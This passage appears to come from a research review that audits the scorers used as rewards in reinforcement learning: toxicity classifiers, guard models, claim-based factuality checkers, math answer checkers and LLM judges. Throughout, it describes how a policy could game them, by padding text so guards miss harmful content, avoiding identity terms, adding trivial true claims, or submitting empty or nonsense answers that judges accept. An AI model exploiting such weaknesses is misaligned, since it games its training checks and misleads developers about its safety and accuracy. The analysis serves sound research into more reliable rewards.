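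The problem is worst among inoffensive texts. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared Perspective with human judgments of three American news programmes. People perceived clear differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective's scores did not reliably distinguish them, and scores in the range from civil to borderline were mostly noise. Most completions from a current chat model would fall in that range. GRPO's normalization would turn the noise into full-sized advantages, and the policy would drift toward whatever wording scores slightly lower.

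Outside comment sections, even a well-chosen cut-off may not help. The review cites a 2025 study by Gervais, Dye and Chin, who compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human codes for incivility. They measured agreement by F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the scorer flags, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33. Political incivility is not quite what Perspective was meant to measure, but the result is still relevant because the same is true of most things a developer might want from a chatbot.

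### Identity terms, slurs and polite hate

Particular words trigger many of Perspective's errors. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported a toxicity score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman". Annotated datasets contain many attacks on minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of hostility.

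*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The table gives its results for Perspective and OpenAI's service on three datasets, each half toxic and half harmless. A miss is a toxic text that the service passes, and a false alarm is a harmless text that it flags. Audits call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive, but the names swap when the score is a reward, because a miss then rewards a bad completion. *J* is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate, as in the theory of noisy rewards.

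| Dataset | Service | Misses | False alarms | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long comments, explicit) | Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 0.76 |
| | OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 0.57 |
| HateXplain (short posts, explicit) | Perspective | 20.6% | 42.3% | 0.37 |
| | OpenAI | 8.9% | 41.1% | 0.50 |
| ToxiGen (implicit, largely machine-written) | Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 0.23 |
| | OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 0.61 |

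ToxiGen mixes harmless statements about minority groups with hateful ones that mostly avoid slurs and swearing. Perspective scored three quarters of the hateful statements below the cut-off for toxicity, but it scored a random hateful statement above a random harmless one 83% of the time. The order was often right even when both scores fell below the cut-off. These misses therefore do less damage to a reward that uses the raw score than to one that converts it to pass or fail, which loses the order of scores below the cut-off.

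A positive *J* implies steady progress only if errors are random, and the services' errors are not. Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to these errors. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made the services more likely to label harmless texts as hate, while words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" made them more likely to miss hateful texts. The services also flagged counterspeech, which responds to hate and often quotes it, and slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group.

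A policy controls its wording, so it could exploit these scoring errors. It could answer a question about the history of gay rights without using the word "gay", or change the subject when asked to explain a slur. A stereotype in warm language would score better than a blunt rebuttal that names the group under attack. If every completion for a prompt has to use the same identity term, the error largely cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean reward of those completions.

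Testing the finished model with the same scorer would not reveal the problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) used helper models fine-tuned on Jigsaw's data to steer the small model GPT-2 away from toxic wording during generation. Perspective rated all the resulting text safe on RealToxicityPrompts and 98.5% of it safe on prompts from ToxiGen. The ToxiGen result is weak evidence that the text was harmless, because Perspective misses most of ToxiGen's hateful statements.

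### Languages and dialects

Perspective scores the same content differently in different languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that a moderator using Perspective's scores would remove four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. The review reports a score of 0.10 for an abusive Hindi word and 0.97 for the same insult in English. If all the completions in a group are in German, most of the bias cancels. But a policy that sometimes answers German questions in English could learn to use English more often, and one that swears could learn to swear in Hindi.

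Dialect has a similar effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of bias in moderation, describes 2019 work by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect, so part of the error comes from the labels.

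General reward models have a related bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared texts in African American Language with matching texts in mainstream English. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts and frequently gave those texts lower scores. A policy trained on such a reward model could score higher by answering in mainstream English, whatever dialect the user writes in.

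### From rude text to harmful help

Developers who want a safe chatbot now mostly use guard classifiers, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Perspective measures whether a text is rude, while a guard measures whether a response helps to cause harm. Polite instructions for making a nerve agent would do well on Perspective but fail the guard, while a page of swearing in a crime novel would pass the guard but do badly on Perspective. A policy trained only on a guard's labels could be rude without losing reward if the guard's safety rules didn't cover insults.

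Later guard models followed the design of Meta's Llama Guard. *Opir* (2026) describes the first version as a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on six categories of harm. The model's prompt includes a written policy that lists the categories, and developers can edit them. When a guard checks a response, it usually also receives the user's request, which provides some of the context that Perspective lacked.

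Label schemes differ between guards. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label matters for training because a refusal almost always counts as safe. With this label, the developer can withhold the reward for refusing a harmless request.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle level, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper that introduces a competing guard, reports F1 scores (out of 100) for both modes on sets of English prompts. On the Aegis set, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The model's labels were the same in both modes, so the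 reversal comes from how each dataset's annotators separated safe texts from unsafe ones.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an average of 90.0 over seven sets of English prompts, against 85.8 for WildGuard, but it uses whichever of strict and loose mode scores better on each set. In strict mode throughout, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2, barely above WildGuard. A reward function has to use one mode, chosen before training. Strict mode would push the policy away from contested subjects, and loose mode would let it say anything the guard classes as merely controversial.

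Guards also differ in how they balance misses against false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developer's own guards with public ones. Llama Guard 4 had the lowest false-alarm rate, 6.8%, while two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had rates between 17.8% and 29.2%. But Llama Guard 4's F1 in English was 13 to 15 points below that of the developer's 4-billion-parameter guard. A guard that misses a lot would often give harmful answers the full reward. If it raised many false alarms instead, a helpful answer to a delicate but harmless question would sometimes score lower than a refusal, and the policy would learn to decline.

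Performance also varies by language, though less for the better guards. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) lists scores for ten languages separately. Across these, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in loose mode scored from 82.7 in Chinese to 91.1 in Arabic, while Llama Guard 4 scored between 60.9 and 72.1.

The labels leave out some harms. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran ShieldGemma-27B, a guard model from Google, on prompts that ask for misinformation. ShieldGemma flagged 6% of them in English and none in Igbo, while Llama Guard 3 flagged far more. A policy trained with ShieldGemma as the reward would receive little penalty for writing misinformation.

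### Long completions

Reasoning models often write thousands of words, but most guards were trained on short texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations. On average, the guards detected 76% of the harmful samples at 256 words and 25% at about 32,800. The table shows the detection rates for four of the configurations.

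| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86% | 76% | 14% | under 1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss comes from the harmless text around the passage. Inside the guards, the share of attention on the harmful passage shrank by a factor of three to five as the text grew.

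A policy could exploit this by padding its completions. Among several harmful completions to the same prompt, the longest would be the most likely to pass as safe, and GRPO would reinforce its length along with its content. A long chain of thought could have the same effect even if the answer isn't padded. Splitting the completion into chunks and checking each one reduces the problem. Chunking with settings adjusted to the length of the text improved the average result of six guards by 22% across five benchmarks.

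WildGuard also collapsed because, at the greatest length, about 40% of its outputs contained no readable verdict, and the audit counted these as errors. A reward function has to assign a score to such outputs. If the code treats everything except "unsafe" as safe, a completion long enough to prevent a readable verdict earns the full reward.

### Moderation services and LLM judges

Hosted moderation services are easy to plug in, but they too can be retrained without notice. According to the 2026 review, OpenAI's free service has thirteen fixed categories and a single model name, and the company can change the model without changing the name. A guard model with downloadable weights stays the same as long as the developer keeps the files.

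An LLM judge lets the developer define what is scored. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to grade politicians' tweets from 0, for civil, to 3. The paper gives the full prompt and the exact model version, so others can repeat the measurement while that version remains available. The prompt includes instructions to ignore whether a claim is true and to give a 0 to any tweet too unclear to evaluate. Both instructions make sense for measuring the tone of existing tweets, but in a reward for civility they would reward a polite falsehood as much as a polite truth and give gibberish the top reward.

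## What factuality scorers measure: audits on fixed text

Three kinds of scorer are described as measuring factuality. Short-answer graders compare an answer with an answer key. Grounding checkers compare a text with a document that the developer supplies. Claim-checking pipelines retrieve evidence from the web or an encyclopedia to estimate whether a text is true. These methods can give different results for the same text. If a patient tells a doctor that ibuprofen is an antibiotic, a summary that repeats this as fact can pass a grounding check against the conversation even though it is false.

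### Short answers

SimpleQA (2024) is a set of short factual questions with a prompt for using a language model as the grader. Given the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, the grader returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Chinese SimpleQA (2025) extends the benchmark to Chinese.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, graded the same answers with GPT-4o and with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. On TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions, switching to gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels. The measured accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, perhaps partly because the calculation excludes answers that gpt-oss-120b left ungraded. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the two graders produced accuracies of 3.4% and 3.0%. SimpleQA's reference answers are mostly names, dates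 and numbers, which leave a grader less to interpret.

Comparing strings takes less compute but is easier to game. FAITH, a 2026 training method, trains its reward model on labels that mark an answer correct if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. If the reference is "12 March 1947", then "1947" passes, and so does a list of ten dates that includes the right one.

A benchmark's handling of refusals can also raise a model's score even when it answers fewer questions correctly. On 500 SimpleQA questions, Amatya and colleagues found that one model answered nine correctly and declined 10%, while a version trained for factuality answered two correctly and declined 93%. The score rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because the published scoring rule excludes refusals.

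### Support from a supplied document

A supplied document limits what a good text should contain, which makes omissions measurable. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, scored the notes that a model wrote from doctor–patient conversations. They used DocLens, a checker in which GPT-4o first lists the claims in each conversation. For every generated note, DocLens then computes two shares:

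- precision, the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports
- recall, the share of the conversation's listed claims that the note covers

The reward is proportional to the F1 of precision and recall, so a note with only one safe sentence scores badly. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a precision of 84% and a recall of 65%, so omissions were the larger problem.

GPT-4o's list defines what counts as complete, so a note gains no recall for mentioning an allergy that the list leaves out. Jhaveri and colleagues call the reward deterministic, but GPT-4o has to extract the claims from each note. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore, a similar claim extractor, twice on the same responses, and it returned identical lists for fewer than half of them.

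A newer design, *FARCA* (2026), uses the verifier's uncertainty. The verifier gives each claim a support score *h* between 0 and 1, which becomes a reward of $2h - 1$. *FARCA* then gives less weight to verdicts that depend little on the key evidence, since these are less likely to be reliable.

Published accuracy figures for such checkers warrant some caution. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous and mislabelled examples in the benchmarks used to test these checkers. Its cleaned collection, CLEARFACTS, corrects the wrong labels and removes the ambiguous examples.

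### Checking a long text claim by claim

Scorers for long texts check one claim at a time because no answer key can cover every good reply to a prompt like "Tell me about Marie Curie". Suppose a completion contains the sentence "Marie Curie, a brilliant physicist, was born in Warsaw in 1867." A splitter turns it into atomic claims about her profession, brilliance, birthplace and year of birth. A filter drops the claim about her brilliance because it is an opinion. The scorer then retrieves evidence for the other claims, a language model judges whether the evidence supports each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score.

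Three successive designs set the pattern:

| | FActScore (2023) | SAFE (2024) | VeriScore (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | All atomic facts | Atomic facts, rewritten to stand alone and filtered for relevance | Only verifiable claims, extracted with nearby sentences as context |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Score | Precision | Precision and recall against a target number of claims | Precision and recall against a target number of claims |

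FActScore's splitter was designed for biographies, and SAFE extended the method to other subjects. VeriScore found that SAFE's relevance check also removed many verifiable claims, so it dropped the check. Used as a reward, VeriScore therefore gives full credit to true statements that have nothing to do with the question.

Researchers have since adapted these evaluators for GRPO. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) introduces a faster version of VeriScore and combines its claim counts with a judgment of the whole answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) uses a verifier that checks the whole completion against eight retrieved passages, without splitting it into claims, and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) checks claims against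 Wikipedia before training, so its reward needs no searches during training.

### How the formula changes the ranking

Let *S* be the number of supported claims in a completion and *T* the total number of claims. Factual precision is $S/T$. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.8, while an answer with only two safe claims, both supported, has a precision of 1.0.

True recall would require a list of everything that a good answer should say. SAFE and VeriScore use a target number of claims, *K*, instead:

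$$R_K = \min(S/K,\ 1), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

where *P* is precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rejected *K* as partly arbitrary. Their reward is

$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

where *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient λ rewards detail and μ rewards relevance and general quality. A completion in the wrong format gets −1.

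The table applies several formulas to four invented answers. Answer D repeats answer A and adds ten trivial true claims. The last row is calculated on the assumption that A's two unsupported claims contradict the evidence.

| Score | A: 8 of 10 supported | B: 2 of 2 | C: 3 of 3 | D: 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| F1 with *K* = 10 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
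| *S*/(*T* + 1) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus detail with λ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus detail with λ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| No contradiction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding 1 to the denominator puts A ahead of B, but the short answer leads again if it adds a third safe claim. A detail term of 0.01 doesn't change that order, but one of 0.1 does. Every formula based on claim counts scores D above A, although D contains the same errors. At λ = 0, a relevance bonus of 0.1, the value that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, would not reverse this ranking even if only A earned it, because A would score 0.83 and D 0.86.

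These results arise because adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the answer's current precision. For the smoothed version, the threshold is $S/(T+1)$. A policy whose answer is 80% precise therefore lowers its expected precision by adding an informative detail that it gets right 70% of the time, and raises it by adding something obvious.

The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for padding, but it penalizes long answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being free of contradiction, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with thirty claims passes 21% of the time.

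The choice of *K* also affects comparisons between studies. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different values of *K*, and the average F1 fell from 0.442 at *K* = 5 to 0.331 at *K* = 29. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, further true claims can't raise its recall.

Li and colleagues replaced the target number with a checklist of facts. To build it, they sampled eight answers per question from the untrained model, kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removed duplicates and unimportant items. This left about 11 facts per question for a 14-billion-parameter model. Recall is the share of these facts that a completion states correctly, so it excludes trivial truths outside the checklist, but also important facts that the untrained model never mentioned.

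### What splitting does to a claim

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's 2026 population, excluding its overseas departments, at 64.5 million. If the splitter drops the year and the exclusion, the verifier may compare the number with a figure for a different year or territory. VeriScore keeps both details in a single claim, so the claim gets no credit if the year is wrong. TriQua scores the population, the year and the exclusion separately, so a wrong year removes one third of the credit.

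On 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had labelled fact by fact, VeriScore's precision differed from the human figure by 9 percentage points on average and correlated with it at 0.88. For TriQua, the difference was 8 points and the correlation 0.89. The biographies were of different people, some much better known than others. GRPO compares several biographies of the same person, which probably differ less in precision, so an error of 9 points could more easily put them in the wrong order.

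Manual checks suggest that a good splitter rarely distorts a text badly. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims. One claim misrepresented the response, and 13 were accurate but hard to interpret without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), a scorer for veterinary answers, had problems in 11 of 120 text segments. Correcting these problems changed the final score by 0.07 on average in the affected segments and by 0.006 across all 120.

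Other pipelines need more repair. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports an audit of an evaluator that breaks research agents' plans and reports into claims and actions. Reviewers found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed, and the figure fell to 4% only in the third round.

When a splitter changes a claim, the score can go up. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the extracted claims may be true even though the response said something else. A text can also mislead even when every claim in it is true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that readers may infer more than the stated facts support. It also reports mixed evidence on whether splitting helps verification, and finds no criterion that guarantees splitting preserves truth.

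Developers choose what score to give texts without checkable claims, like the refusal in the example about minutes and days. For one model that gave very short answers, Amatya and colleagues report an average precision of 0.10 if empty answers count as zero and 0.78 if they are excluded.

### Missing evidence and wrong verdicts

VeriScore gives a true claim the same score as a false one when its search finds no support for the claim. Figures from Li and colleagues suggest how often this matters. They compared about 693,000 claims from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The verifier found support for 80% and a contradiction for 4%, and could not settle 17%. A scorer that credits only supported claims would penalize about four unsettled claims for every contradicted one. Some of the unsettled claims were surely fabrications, but others were true statements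 that Wikipedia doesn't contain or that the search missed.

The choice of source can change which model scores higher. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote at length, and the models' ranking changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web results had supported. Li and colleagues replaced FActScore's original copy of Wikipedia because it was out of date. A policy scored against an outdated copy would lose reward for correctly stating anything that had changed since the copy was made.

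Chen, Asai and colleagues check only for contradictions with the retrieved evidence, so claims that the evidence doesn't mention pass, whether they are true or invented. Invented claims are most likely to pass on obscure subjects. If none of the retrieved passages are relevant, every completion in the group passes and the group provides no training signal. To reduce this risk, the researchers collected up to ten web pages per prompt in advance and discarded prompts with fewer than three.

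Even when the judge has the evidence, it makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting supported claims. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, two people labelled 300 claims using web results. Where the two agreed with each other, their labels matched VeriScore's verdict on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The evidence supported the other 35% of the rejected claims.

VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in an average biography from the untrained Llama model. If the audit's rates held for all of these claims, about 17 would have support, and VeriScore would be rejecting roughly a third of those. The estimate is rough because the audit covered several models and the annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims. If VeriScore wrongly rejects unusual details more often than familiar facts, the reward will push the policy toward familiar facts.

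Verifiers that work without evidence introduce further error. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict from the claim alone whether Wikipedia would support it. On a balanced test set, their 14-billion-parameter version matched the labels 83% of the time, but those labels came from another language model.

### Repeated, trivial and irrelevant claims

VeriScore counted "was a community leader" twice in one biography because the second version had a small grammatical error. In another biography, it accepted song titles as claims. A third response consisted of an admission of ignorance about the garden designer Diego Suarez, followed by an explanation of what garden designers do. Its smoothed precision, as computed in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, was 0.93.

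Such padding is common. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, each model that wrote at length included true but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies. Filtering out these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual requests. The true effect is probably smaller, since annotators confirmed only 55% of the removed claims as irrelevant.

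Padding becomes more effective if the scorer checks only some of the claims to save money. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models an audit that draws a few claims at random and passes the text if all of them have support. With *n* claims, *f* of them false, and *b* checks, the chance of passing is

$$\binom{n-f}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}$$

A text with two false claims among ten has a 22% chance of passing a check of five claims chosen at random. Adding seventy true claims raises that chance to 88%.

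### Cost and delay

A slow scorer delays every GRPO update. Li and colleagues timed three scorers on 50 responses, using models of about 14 billion parameters on two H100 processors. The table gives averages per response.

| Scorer | One at a time | In parallel | Searches | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 s | 10.6 s | 52 | 56,000 |
| VeriScore | 235 s | 10.9 s | 33 | 336,000 |
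| Li and colleagues' rewards | 57 s | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,500 |

Their training runs used 64 prompts per step and eight completions per prompt. Generating the 512 completions took about 35 seconds. Scoring them took 1,056 seconds with FActScore and 127 seconds with their own rewards, which needed about 20 hours of preparation.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut VeriScore's time per response from two minutes to under five seconds by running extraction, searches and verification in parallel, but the scorer alone used 32 H100 processors. *VeriFastScore* (2025) puts the cost of VeriScore's searches at about 1.7 cents per response, which would come to roughly $9 for a step with 512 completions. Human verification costs about $4 per response.

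Replacing the pipeline with a single model takes less compute, but it doesn't always work. The VeriFastScore paper describes an attempt to train a model that reads a response and its evidence and outputs a factuality score directly, for use as a reward. The attempt was abandoned because the model's scores correlated poorly with the reference scores. The contradiction check by Chen, Asai and colleagues also reads everything in one pass, but only has to return yes or no. With a 32-billion-parameter verifier, it processed two to four times as many responses in the same time as a VeriScore reward.

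## What answer checkers and reasoning graders measure: audits on fixed text

An answer checker compares a completion's final answer with an answer key and ignores the reasoning. A reasoning grader scores that reasoning, usually one step at a time. Researchers have audited both kinds of scorer on finished solutions, and some also trained a policy with the scorers they audited.

### How a rule-based checker works

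Suppose the answer key has 3600 and a completion ends with `\boxed{3{,}600}` minutes. In LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for formulas, the `\boxed` command draws a frame around the final answer, and prompts often ask for it. A rule-based checker then works in three stages:

1. It extracts the answer, in this case whatever is inside the last box. If there is no box, it may look for a phrase such as "the answer is" or take the last number.
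2. It normalizes the answer by removing spaces, thousands separators and formatting commands, which leaves 3600.
3. It compares the result with the key. Some checkers only compare strings. Others also compare numerical values within a tolerance, or use a computer algebra program to test whether two expressions are equal.

Each stage can introduce mistakes. Extraction alone can shift a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

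### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) tested three common checkers on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The answers that a checker accepted were almost always correct, with a precision of at least 99% on mathematics. The table shows recall, the share of correct answers that each checker accepted. The last column covers general science, and the others cover mathematics datasets.

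| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Average recall on mathematics was between 86% and 93%. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the answer key had π/4. Recall was lower for strong reasoning models than for weaker ones, because the stronger models solve more of the complex problems whose answers are hard to compare.

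*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 226,000 answers that another rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. All came from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases confirmed all but one. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not a false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. The model had written four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, so if the checker rightly accepted nearly all the others, it rejected only about a tenth of the correct answers, which would be consistent with the recall figures in the table. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

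Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong. Four configurations accepted very different shares:

- a string normalizer descended from DeepSeekMath's code: 95.2%
- a cascade that compares strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions: 87.3%
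- Math-Verify with its default LaTeX setting: 79.9%
- Math-Verify set to read plain expressions: 53.8%

The string normalizer's lead is partly an artefact of the scoring. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the normalizer's score excludes rewritten sets and unreduced fractions. It rejected all of these, and including them would lower its acceptance rate to about 87%.

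Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of Math-Verify's failures in its default setting. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Math-Verify did much better on the model-written solutions that Huang and colleagues collected, probably because real models don't add stray punctuation to every answer. A developer can remove most of these errors by stripping the punctuation before comparing answers.

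The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it processed, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. If the training code turns a crash into a reward of 0, these become false negatives too. The cascade also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates a relative error of 0.01%. For example, it counts 10,001 as equal to 10,000. The other three configurations rejected all such answers.

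### What the rejections cost in training

False negatives do more damage under GRPO when they affect a whole group. A policy may write the answer to a problem in the same form every time, and a checker that can't parse that form gives every completion a 0. Early in GRPO runs by Xu and colleagues, Prime Verifier marked every completion wrong for 50% of the prompts. When language models relabelled the same completions, only 35% of the prompts had no correct completion. The difference is 15% of the prompts, which gave no training signal even though the policy had solved each of them at least once.

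Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to recover these answers by rechecking only what the rules reject. Using it added about 6% to training time. After training with TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.8% after training with the rules alone.

Nearly all of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the researchers built from problems with hard-to-check answers. Accuracy there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the average of the other three benchmarks rose only from 49.5% to 49.7%. A second policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math and 1.6 on the other three. Prime Verifier graded those three, so it may have missed some improvement. The rules had also misgraded the problems used for training, so the gain would probably be smaller on a typical dataset.

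### Language models as verifiers

A model-based verifier reads the policy's answer and the reference answer and decides whether they match. It can recognize that 45° equals π/4 without a rule for converting angles, but it tends to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The useful signal, *J*, was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

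Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two, sending an answer to a model only if Math-Verify had rejected it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, using either the rules alone or one of several combinations. On DeepScaleR, adding an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and made training take 25.7% longer.

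Fine-tuning that reasoning model on verification examples made it more accurate on fixed answers but worse as a reward. Its recall on the answers that Math-Verify rejects rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. The table compares the fine-tuned model with general-verifier, another fine-tuned model of the same size. The mathematics rows give the average over six benchmarks, and the science row gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions.

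| Training data | Before training | Rules alone | Rules + general-verifier | Rules + their fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct (science) | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

These are the best checkpoints of each run, so they don't show how badly some runs ended. On DeepScaleR, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards surged after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell. The policy had started submitting single characters or long stretches of nonsense, which the verifier accepted.

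The researchers then tested 16 model-based verifiers on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before the verdict were often fooled, and one kind of answer fooled one of them 78% of the time. xVerify, which returns a verdict directly, was fooled about 1% of the time or less by the main kinds. In a training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. But a verifier that resists hacking may not be a much better reward than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report that in another study, using xVerify as the reward improved on the rule-based Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

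A high failure rate on deceptive answers does not always lead to reward hacking either. For several kinds of deceptive answer, the off-the-shelf reasoning model accepted more than a fifth, yet the policy trained with it didn't exploit this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to discover how.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often LLM judges accept a response with no content. They submitted ten such responses, each a symbol or a stock phrase that might open a solution, as answers to questions from five datasets. The judges could see the reference answer. The table shows the average acceptance rate, the rate for the worst combination of response and dataset, and ordinary accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark for verifiers.

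| Judge | Average | Worst case | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Ordinary accuracy predicts this weakness poorly. Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two thirds of the empty responses and Master-RM-7B accepts almost none. Math-Verify would look like the worst choice by ordinary accuracy, at 67.0%. The general-purpose judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

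Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B supplied the reward, and the policy's completions shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of introductory phrases with no solution. The researchers built Master-RM by fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on 160,000 ordinary grading examples and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. They did not report a training run that used Master-RM as the reward.

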